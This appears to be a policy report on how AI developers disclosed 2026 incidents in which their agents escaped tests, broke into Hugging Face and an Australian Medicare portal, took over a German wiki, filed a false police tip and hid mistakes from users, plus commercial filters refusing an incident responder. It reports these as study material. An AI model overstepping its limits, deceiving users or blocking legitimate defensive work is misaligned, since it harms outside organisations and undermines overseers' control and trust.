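A rival can sometimes copy a stronger model's abilities without its weights by training its own model on the stronger model's answers, which it can collect through ordinary paid access. This practice, called distillation, worries American developers enough that competitors have begun to act together against it.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links Kimi K3's weakness at cyber exploits to an allegation that Moonshot copied Anthropic's model in this way. This is plausible because the public versions of closed American models have safeguards that restrict dangerous cyber requests, so a developer copying them would see few good examples of the hardest exploits. A model trained on the remaining answers could do well in general and still fail at taking control of Chrome. But the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had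 spent less effort on training for cyber tasks. According to Axios, Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, so a developer can build such skills without relying only on a competitor's answers.

The allegation can't establish how much of the open-weight lag is due to distillation. Measuring this properly would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the rival's answers and one without, and comparing them.

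Distillation matters for incident reports because logs contain a model's outputs. A short alert gives someone copying the model nothing to train on, but a large archive of an agent's commands and reasoning might show how it solves difficult problems. A developer could therefore have a commercial reason to withhold full transcripts even if they contained no trade secrets. Releasing selected extracts would carry much less of this risk, but outsiders would have to trust whoever chose them.

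### What testers find with more access

The value of logs and weights to responders depends on how much they can learn from them beyond what the model's answers show. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by training a hidden objective into a model and asking four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model failed. Because only one team had restricted access, a difference in skill could explain the result. The successful teams also had training data, which a developer might be even less willing to hand over in an emergency than its logs.

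The government tests of hacking skills show how access changes what evaluators can measure. The two institutes tested the closed American models in the Kimi K3 comparison with system-level safeguards switched off. A tester with only public access would have had trouble telling a refusal from a lack of ability. Kimi K3's weights were not yet public, and the hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run on it. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models. The institutes didn't test the same model with and without the extra access, so their results can't be used to quantify its value.

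Watching a model's actions also has limits. AISI could see exactly where each model stopped in the simulated attack, but could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. After a real escape, that difference would affect what responders should expect the model to do next.

Dated records of an incident may be easier to share than any information about the model. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 exploited flaws and found no published date for when a vendor learned of or acknowledged any of them, so outsiders couldn't calculate how quickly any single vendor had responded. They could trace the dates they did have to their origins, and doing so showed that 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement were really the dates on which someone had published exploit code. A responder who received only the summary figures could not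 have caught this error. METR and Redwood Research have examined an AI company's incident from outside, but an AI developer could publish a dated timeline, which would reveal little to a rival or an attacker, without waiting for such an investigation.

Open weights have helped responders in at least one real attack. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own engineers, so its success is probably weak evidence of what a hospital could do with the same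 weights.

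## What developers disclosed in the AI incidents of 2026

Several times in 2026, AI developers had to tell outsiders that their models had done something unauthorised on somebody else's computers. Each disclosure delay has up to three parts: the time until the developer noticed, the time until it told those affected, and the time until it told the public. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) similarly describes one of these episodes as involving at least three different clocks. Commercial secrecy and hazard can directly explain only the delay after the developer notices, because a company can't conceal an event it doesn't know about.

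### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. Agents running on these models broke into Hugging Face while looking for material that would help them solve the test. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days after the break-in ended. By then it knew that autonomous agents had attacked it, but not which model they ran on. OpenAI later published a technical report with a detailed chronology.

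| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the internet when they shouldn't |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to a cybersecurity test, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have compromised an internal service and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
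| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes, without knowing the source |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the breach affects OpenAI's own data |
| 19 July | A third alert starts the investigation that leads to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies match their evidence |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one |

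Counting from 8 July, OpenAI took 11 days to notice the activity that led it to the break-in, one more day to tell Hugging Face and another to tell the public. Staff had already seen agents misbehaving in May, June and early July, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp that the agents were communicating with one another or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its monitoring had worked, at least in part, but the people who looked at the alerts misjudged them.

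The starting date is also debatable. In May, agents in other OpenAI tests used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and on 26 May they used some to create a repository on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this to the July attack. But if creating the repository counts as the first harmful action, the account in the August report came three months after it.

OpenAI did report one problem quickly. On 6 July, the day after staff found the compromised service, it told JFrog, which makes the software, about a flaw the agents had exploited. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure gave OpenAI an obvious recipient and a familiar procedure for that report. OpenAI had no such recipient or procedure for reporting that its agents were behaving in ways nobody intended, and it had no obvious reason to call Hugging Face, which the agents had not yet broken into.

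### How the two companies made the match

Hugging Face's post was open coordination in the strict sense, since anyone could read it four days before OpenAI made the connection, but it seems to have done little to help OpenAI make it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after reading the post, but only as a customer worried about its own data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report does, citing a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.) The alert of 19 July came from OpenAI's own monitoring and concerned attacks on its own infrastructure, which weren't part of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says it saw no connection between the two at the time.

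On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident response. It had also found the same account, and the address of an OpenAI server, while investigating its attacker.

Hugging Face's post did not include the credentials, the account or the server address, which identified the source. OpenAI would have had good reason to call about the credentials even if Hugging Face had published nothing. Publication may have made the conversation easier, because a company that has already admitted a breach has less to hide. It also helped others, because Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and told other defenders what an attack by a swarm of agents looks like.

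More specific information might have produced the match sooner. If Hugging Face had already found the outside account and the server address by 16 July, publishing them would have given OpenAI something to search for in its own records. But publishing them would also have risked implicating an innocent company, or alerting a human attacker to what Hugging Face knew. A private query to the main AI developers would have avoided most of that risk. The four days mattered because OpenAI didn't stop the tests until after the alert of 19 July, and on that day agents gained much wider control of its research infrastructure.

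Once the two companies had shared their findings, neither commercial secrecy nor the risk of releasing dangerous information delayed the first announcement. The full report took another 36 days. During that time, OpenAI worked with JFrog to reproduce the flaws and check the patches. The report describes the flaws in such detail that publishing it before the patches were ready would have been reckless, which justifies some of the delay. Reconstructing what the agents had done must also have taken time.

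Legal exposure may also have influenced the report. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and of who knew about it, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI over the incident, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless. OpenAI brought in outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers, as companies often do after a breach to help keep findings out of court. But the report still includes OpenAI's admission about early signals, which a cautious lawyer would want to cut.

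### Commercial models that refused to help the victim

Hugging Face also faced the dual-use problem as a defender. It wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. It says it first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

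This first-hand account confirms press reports that commercial models had refused. Fortune (2026) mentions one unnamed model from a leading American company, whereas Hugging Face refers to several models and providers. Nobody has named them, so outsiders can't check what the filters blocked or whether a vetted customer could have had the filters lifted. Hugging Face also makes its money from a site that hosts open-weight models, which gives it a reason to tell this story. However, it explicitly wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, and it passed its complaint to the providers.

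The refusals were due to concern about hazard rather than commercial secrecy, since the providers would have been glad to sell the service. They blocked access to a capability, not to information. Hugging Face doesn't say how long the refusals delayed its work, but it published within days of the attack, so the delay can't have been very long. A company without the hardware or staff to run GLM-5.2 would have had to read the log by hand or go without the analysis.

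Hugging Face found that using its own computers had another advantage, because the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in it never left the company. Even if a commercial provider had accepted the log, Hugging Face would have been giving live credentials to another firm during a break-in.

### An Australian health portal and a Philadelphia police website

On 18 June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by writing to a public mailbox. The breach was public by 26 September, when Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, listed it among recent disclosures about OpenAI's models.

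OpenAI found the access in August, so detection took between 44 and 74 days, and the government then waited another 10 to 40 days for a warning. Late detection accounts for at least half of the 84 days. The risk of helping attackers is a poor explanation for the rest, because they learn nothing from a private warning to a system's owner. OpenAI wrote to a public mailbox, which suggests that it had no established contact, much like the GitGuardian researcher whose nine emails to CISA went unanswered. The lack of a contact doesn't explain why OpenAI took at least ten days to write. It may have been investigating, worried about its reputation, or overloaded. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in September that the company's review of its agents' behaviour had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

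On the night of 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. It claimed to remember seeing someone matching a description near the scene. Anthropic discovered the false tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic published its report two days later, on 9 October.

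The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Nearly all of the delay was in detecting. The police could not have raised the alarm themselves, because the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that they found it in the site's records only after Anthropic told them. Hugging Face could see that it was being attacked, whereas the police had only a message marked as spam. When an agent's action looks like ordinary nuisance traffic, the developer may be the only party able to recognise it.

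None of this information would have helped an attacker or revealed a trade secret, so neither concern can explain why the police weren't told for nine days. Embarrassment might explain it, but so might workload, since Anthropic was dealing with several such cases at once. The same report disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August, after a practice version of the form failed to load. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. Preparing all the notices together could easily take a week, though the police would probably have preferred to be told by phone on 28 September.

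The Philadelphia case also exposes a weakness in the federal definition of a control incident, which requires the agent to breach limits its operator set. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Someone could argue that the model stayed within its limits when it sent false evidence to a murder inquiry, so a reporting rule based on that definition might not cover the event.

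### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The incidents dated back to April, according to an Anadolu Agency report of 31 July, so the earliest became public three to four months after it happened. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of earlier tests, so for most of that time it probably had the evidence in its own records but had not looked for it.

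Anthropic's scan of 141,000 transcripts found three hacking incidents but missed a fourth, which the company had disclosed by 9 September, according to Reuters. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, and a search for something that rare has to be extremely sensitive while raising few false alarms. One miss among four known cases is too little evidence to estimate how many others remain, but it shows that a company can search hard, report everything it finds and still leave an affected organisation uninformed.

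Commercial secrecy may contribute indirectly to this sort of delay. Only Anthropic held the transcripts, so no outsider could repeat the scan with a different method and find the case it had missed. But publishing all 141,000 transcripts would have been a bad solution, because transcripts of successful break-ins are dual-use information and a competitor could train its own model on them. An outside check would have required giving reviewers access to the transcripts under conditions.

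### Where the time went

The table breaks down the delays in the four cases. The Hugging Face delays are counted from 8 July, when the agents reached the internet. The dates give ranges for the Medicare portal, and only a total delay for the earliest of Anthropic's evaluation breaches.

| Case | Until the developer noticed | Until it told those affected | Until the public knew | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
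| Hugging Face | 11 days | 1 day | 1 day | 13 days |
| Medicare portal | 44–74 days | 10–40 days | up to 16 days | up to 100 days |
| Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days | 2 days | 83 days |
| Anthropic's evaluation breaches | – | – | – | 3–4 months |

Late detection accounted for most of the delay in the Hugging Face and Philadelphia incidents, and probably in Anthropic's evaluation breaches. In the Medicare incident, it accounted for at least 44 of at most 100 days. The risk of spreading hazardous information can't explain any of the time developers took to inform those affected, and it explains only part of the public's wait for OpenAI's technical report. Commercial secrecy remains a possible explanation for any period when a developer knew about an incident and had told nobody. The longest such period, up to 40 days, was in the Medicare incident, where the lack of a proper contact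 was also most visible.

These cases don't support the idea that developers know everything and hide it. However, they are limited to incidents in which the developer eventually told the people affected.

### An incident OpenAI knew about and didn't report

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by the agents, rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history and published their findings on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

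OpenAI officials knew about the wiki and chose not to disclose it, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, which cites an earlier Reuters report. OpenAI said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Neither reason concerns the danger of disclosing it. Strangers could reconstruct the episode from public pages, so withholding it kept little from attackers.

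It is harder to tell whether OpenAI was protecting its reputation or applying a rule that happened to suit it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the episode was neither. A company with no duty to report a mildly embarrassing incident will usually keep quiet, without necessarily thinking of this as concealment. But NDTV reports that OpenAI acknowledged other incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after third parties had made them public. That pattern makes reputation a more likely motive than it would be if the wiki incident were the only case.

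The researchers could find the wiki because the agents had written on a public website that kept its history. If the agents had used a private server, the episode might still be unknown.

### Manifold's ledger of rogue agents

A larger set of cases comes from the company Manifold Security, which keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that on 30 October the ledger held 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. Companies had taken a median of 70 days from the agent's first action to disclose them. Only 24% of incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version. Manifold also found that companies had not fully revealed 92% of the "core details" of the agents' setup, such as their instructions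 and reasoning settings.

Manifold sells security for AI systems, and potential customers are more likely to buy if they believe rogue agents are common and developers are secretive. The dates should be fairly reliable because they come from public reports that others can check. Whether a company has "fully" disclosed a root cause is more subjective, and a stricter or more lenient reader could probably get a figure quite different from 24%.

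A more serious problem is that the ledger includes only disclosed incidents and omits those that developers never noticed or never reported. Their disclosure delay is still growing. The median delay for the 59 disclosed incidents is that of the 30th-fastest. If another 20 had occurred and remained unknown, the true median would be the delay of the 40th-fastest disclosed incident. With 60 or more unknown incidents, the median incident would be one the public hasn't heard of.

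There may well be that many. Mills reports, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in September, many of them not yet public. One can't just add these to Manifold's 59, because they include failed attempts and tests in which the developer was deliberately provoking the model, and most aren't known to have caused harm outside the company. Even so, if only one in a thousand belonged in the ledger, they would add tens of entries.

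Two other biases affect the median in opposite directions. Recent incidents can appear only if companies disclosed them quickly, which makes the median too low, as it did with the early figures for coronavirus genomes. The Hugging Face break-in led developers to search old records and publish a backlog of incidents, some of which might otherwise have stayed hidden, and their long delays raise the median. Seventy days is a reasonable description of the incidents that became public by October 2026, but not an estimate of how long the next disclosure will take.

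The figure is close to the 74-day median for sharing flu genomes before the pandemic and far above Britain's 16-day median for coronavirus genomes. But the comparison favours the virology laboratories, because their delay is counted from when someone deliberately takes a sample, whereas an agent's first harmful action may go unnoticed for months. It is fairer to count a developer's delay from when it discovers the incident. By that measure, Anthropic took 11 days to publish the Philadelphia case and OpenAI took two to publish the Hugging Face case, both faster than the British median. The Medicare case was slower. Developers can evidently share a short account as quickly as virologists shared a genome, provided they have discovered the incident and decide to disclose it.

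AI developers' disclosures are much less complete than the genomes shared during COVID-19, however. Another laboratory can design a test from a published genome, but a disclosure without a root cause gives other developers little idea of what to fix. The risk of misuse could justify withholding a cause until a patch is ready. It is a weaker reason to omit the model's name and version, although a name might occasionally point attackers to a model with weaknesses they can exploit. Commercial motives seem a more likely explanation for those omissions, as does a company using someone else's model and not recording the version.

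Some security professionals would accept a delay if the right people hear first. Jack Nelson, who runs security at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that this may mean contacting a product's users before going public. He proposed the catalogue of software flaws as an imperfect model for what a disclosure should contain. Hal Lonas, the chief technology officer of Trulioo, thought that 70 days "might as well be two years", but that the proper interval depends on the kind of incident and how long repairs take. Manifold's median measures the time to public disclosure and doesn't separate out private warnings, so we can't use it to determine whether the delays were too long.

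### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on American exchanges must disclose in their filings the risks and events that a reasonable investor would consider important. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested how often known AI incidents appear in these filings. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports, and could match 307 to 21 listed companies. They then read what each company filed over the following 12 months.

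Only four filings identified the incident. Another three described a direct legal consequence without naming the event, bringing the total to seven substantive disclosures, or 2.3%. These disclosures usually involved large sums or formal proceedings. Zillow, the property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its driverless-taxi business. For most of the other incidents, the companies wrote in general terms about the risks of AI, and their wording matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 cases. Chincholikar and Chawla detected no tendency for more severe incidents to receive more disclosure, but seven cases are far too few to rule one out.

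The result shows that securities filings are a poor source of news about AI incidents. It does not show that companies concealed 300 incidents, since all of them were already public, or they would not have been in the database. An incident can also injure someone without being important to the finances of a company the size of Alphabet, so Chincholikar and Chawla do not claim that the companies broke the law.

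The sample also leaves out much of the AI frontier because Chincholikar and Chawla dropped 243 incidents involving private firms, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the remaining 307. Removing the five companies with the most incidents leaves 53 incidents, of which 92.5% still had no substantive disclosure, so the finding doesn't depend entirely on a few large companies.

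*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a similar gap in what companies told investors. For half of the 1,901 incidents it matched to filings, the company had never warned investors about the relevant type of risk, either before or after the incident. The filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

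Allmendinger and colleagues used two Claude models to classify the incidents and filings. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model agreed closely with a human coder. The two studies aren't fully independent, because both draw on the AI Incident Database and on many of the same large companies. But they used different methods, and both put reporting of specific incidents at around 2%. Both also give the same explanation, which is that companies tell investors about events that threaten the company, so they report harm to outsiders only when it becomes expensive. This is a fifth reason for silence, in addition to the four commercial motives, and it doesn't involve a wish to hide anything.

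Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October 2026. If the offering goes ahead, the company will come under the same rules as Alphabet and Meta. On this evidence, that alone would produce very few additional incident reports, because an incident such as a false tip in a spam folder is unlikely to matter to investors.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets rules for its own disclosures, along with its first six reports of unexpected behaviour. The framework defines misalignment as behaviour that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, so it can cover episodes that aren't security breaches, such as the German wiki. The reports describe cases such as models hiding mistakes from users and agents putting files on the public internet without permission.

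In a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI wrote that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" because it often waited until it could combine several cases in one report or add them to the documentation for a new model. One of the six incidents dated from October 2025, about 11 months before the public heard of it. Some laboratories similarly held back coronavirus genomes until their papers were ready.

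Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express. OpenAI said it hoped its framework would be a first step towards common standards.

Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case of unexpected model behaviour. Safety and alignment staff then investigate it and place it on one of three tracks. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the tracks.

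| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, may affect third parties or need a wider safety review | None |

This is an improvement for the simpler cases. Twelve business days is a little over two weeks, about the same as the British median for genomes. OpenAI also promises to publish before it has fully solved the problem, which should stop it from saving cases up. Each report is to describe what happened, any harm it did and how the company discovered it.

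The cases that matter most to outsiders have no deadline. OpenAI says the Hugging Face break-in would have belonged on the large-investigation track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare case, which affected a foreign government, presumably would have too. That open-ended track also covers notifying third parties, so the published targets don't limit how long a victim might wait to hear from OpenAI.

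Developers can be given a deadline for a short first notice of an incident without being given one for the full report. Leaving the full report open-ended is reasonable when an investigation is complex, because a rushed account may be wrong or may expose a flaw before anyone has fixed it. In July, OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day the two companies matched their evidence, told the public the next day, and spent five more weeks on the details. It could easily have met a deadline for the first notice without rushing the investigation.

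The framework also does not address slow detection, which was the largest part of the delay in Philadelphia and at Hugging Face. Giving any employee the right to raise a case might have helped in May and June, when some staff had noticed odd behaviour that senior people didn't yet understand, but employees can't report an incident that appears only in transcripts nobody has read.

Outsiders also can't use the reports to calculate how often models misbehave. OpenAI warned that the first six weren't evidence of frequency, didn't cover every case it knew about, and weren't representative of the cases' severity. Its staff still decide what to publish largely by judgement, though the company says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. OpenAI officials who knew that agents had taken over somebody else's wiki chose not to report it.

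## Confidential sharing among competitors

A developer that won't tell the public about an incident can still warn its rivals in private. The largest American developers have had a formal channel for this since 28 March 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part, but xAI and Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai do not.

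### What the Forum's members agreed to share

The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). The second is threats, by which the Forum means attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as a new ability to help with biological weapons, attack computers or act autonomously. Before the agreement, the Forum tried the idea on a small scale by arranging for researchers at other firms to hear about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

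Under the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, information goes only to members, who may use it only for nine listed safety or security purposes. A member that learns of a jailbreak from a rival may strengthen its own filters or tests, but may not use the information to plan a competing product. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The text of the agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether a member may share anonymously, how soon it is expected to share, or what happens if it leaks information.

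The evidence that the agreement works comes entirely from the Frontier Model Forum, which its members fund. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum's progress update of February 2026, says that members have shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the exchange to write guidance and build test sets for dual-use prompts, which are requests about biology or hacking that could come from a researcher or an attacker. In May it added that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms. It gave no count of exchanges and no example of a flaw that one member fixed because of another's warning.

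Outside assessments therefore contain little detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) said the details of implementation and use were unclear, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* found very few public details of how the mechanism works. The Forum's claims are still plausible, because security teams gain a lot and lose little by sharing jailbreaks. But the claims describe colleagues building up shared knowledge over months, which is a different task from raising an alarm overnight.

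The three categories also fit a control incident poorly, because the Forum defines threats as dangers to a model, and in a control incident the model endangers others. A member could still report its escaped agents as a capability of concern, since that category includes autonomy. The Forum also argues that voluntary channels suit near-misses and early signals better than formal reports do. The agreement therefore probably allows such a warning, but nothing public suggests that it requires one.

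### No known warning during the incidents of 2026

No public account of the 2026 incidents mentions a warning that passed through the Forum. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of them from independent researchers, the AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. This is limited evidence that no warning was shared, because a confidential warning that worked might leave no public trace. In early September, an OpenAI spokesperson told ITPro that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment in training, testing and use (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). OpenAI had by then been party to the agreement for more than 17 months, so it evidently didn't regard the Forum's arrangements as such a standard.

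When OpenAI staff first noticed their agents misusing the internet in late May, Anthropic's models had already broken into real organisations. Anthropic disclosed those break-ins nine days after OpenAI went public about Hugging Face, so learning of a rival's problem was apparently enough to make it look for its own. A private warning in May might have prompted the same search almost two months earlier. But OpenAI couldn't have sent one, because its leaders hadn't recognised that there was anything to warn about.

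Anthropic's fourth case came to light through an outside reviewer rather than a rival. According to ITPro, the case dated from January, and Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR.

The Forum's membership is a more basic limitation. Hugging Face, the Australian health service, the Philadelphia police and the owner of the German wiki are outside it, so even a fully successful exchange among the six members would not have reached them. With such a channel, Hugging Face could have had a contact at the Forum privately ask all six developers about the server address it had found. This would have required very little of the members.

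Public Citizen, an American consumer group, argued after the break-in that voluntary industry initiatives can't replace government oversight. The incidents support the narrower conclusion that a group of developers can't protect outsiders it has no way of contacting. Hal Lonas of Trulioo complained to IT Brew that the background information-sharing security staff rely on elsewhere is "just not there" for AI agents. His company isn't a member of the Forum either, so he would not have seen anything its members shared with one another.

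### Joint action against copying

The Forum does seem to have carried urgent information when its members were the victims. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors' attempts to copy their models through distillation. Later in April, a White House memo accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts for such copying, and promised to help companies coordinate against them.

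Sharing is useful here because each company sees only the accounts on its own service. If the same network of accounts is also querying a rival, a list of suspicious addresses can help both companies block the network. Sharing the list gives away little and doesn't embarrass the sender. The culprits are outside the group, and the government approves of the sharing.

Almost all of this is reversed when a developer's own agents cause the harm. The company sharing the information is responsible for the harm, the victim is usually an outsider, and rivals may learn something about an unreleased model. Models of information sharing between competitors predict this difference, because firms in them withhold news that would make customers wary of the whole industry. The copying case shows that the three companies can exchange sensitive information about a live threat, which weakens the excuse that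 secrecy or antitrust law makes such exchanges impossible. Given the difference in incentives, however, it is poor evidence that they would do so to protect somebody else.

Bloomberg's account doesn't establish how much the companies shared or whether they stopped any copying. The Forum had described its agreement as narrowly concerned with national security and public safety, and protecting revenue from competitors stretches that description. The companies could reply that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, which is a genuine safety concern.

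### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal commentary from October 2026, give a fair idea of which category exchanges between AI developers fall into.

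| Exchange between developers | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Model flaws, signs of an attacker, defensive methods, incident reports | Unlikely to raise concerns if it leaves out commercial plans |
| Joint safety research and testing | Rule of reason |
| Capabilities, training investment, release dates | Closer to the line |
| An agreement to pause or slow development | May count as restricting output |
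| Prices or the division of customers | Illegal |

Sharing an alert, a flaw or a remedy is in the safest row. It becomes riskier when a warning also reveals what an unreleased model can do or when its developer plans to release it, and the Forum's category of "capabilities of concern" is more likely to reveal such details than the other two. A sender can usually leave them out. A rival that receives the warning can then decide by itself whether to stop its own tests, which isn't an agreement because each company decides independently.

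In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted such exchanges from antitrust law when companies make them for cybersecurity purposes. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research shared between AI developers, but would prefer Congress to say so explicitly. Congress also gave the Act an expiry date and let it lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, so a cautious company might hesitate to rely on it.

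The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), an American free-market think tank, argues that the 2014 statement is too narrow for AI. The statement was written with threat signatures and internet addresses in mind, and doesn't clearly cover jailbreaks or poisoned training data. This gap is real but probably small, because a jailbreak is also technical information about an attack, and it would be strange for an agency to tolerate sharing information about one kind of attack but prosecute sharing it about another.

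When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on the market. Felstead thinks fear of regulators may explain that, and it is his best example of legal doubt deterring useful cooperation. The example is suggestive at most, because commercial secrecy would explain the choice just as well, since few companies would give an unreleased model to their closest rival under any antitrust rules.

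He proposes that Congress add an AI exemption to the 2015 Act or amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts judge research ventures under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The research act excludes agreements to restrict output, so he would allow temporary, reviewable pauses tied to specific dangers, such as a newly found vulnerability. Without new legislation, the agencies could issue guidelines, or the Justice Department could review particular arrangements in advance at the companies' request.

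The agencies took a first step towards guidelines in February 2026, when they asked the public what should replace the general guidance on collaboration between competitors that they had withdrawn in December 2024. The Competitive Enterprise Institute was among those that asked for a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security. The consultation seems not to have produced guidance by the autumn. In September Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was still weighing guidance on AI safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether clearer agency guidance was necessary.

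### The case against an exemption

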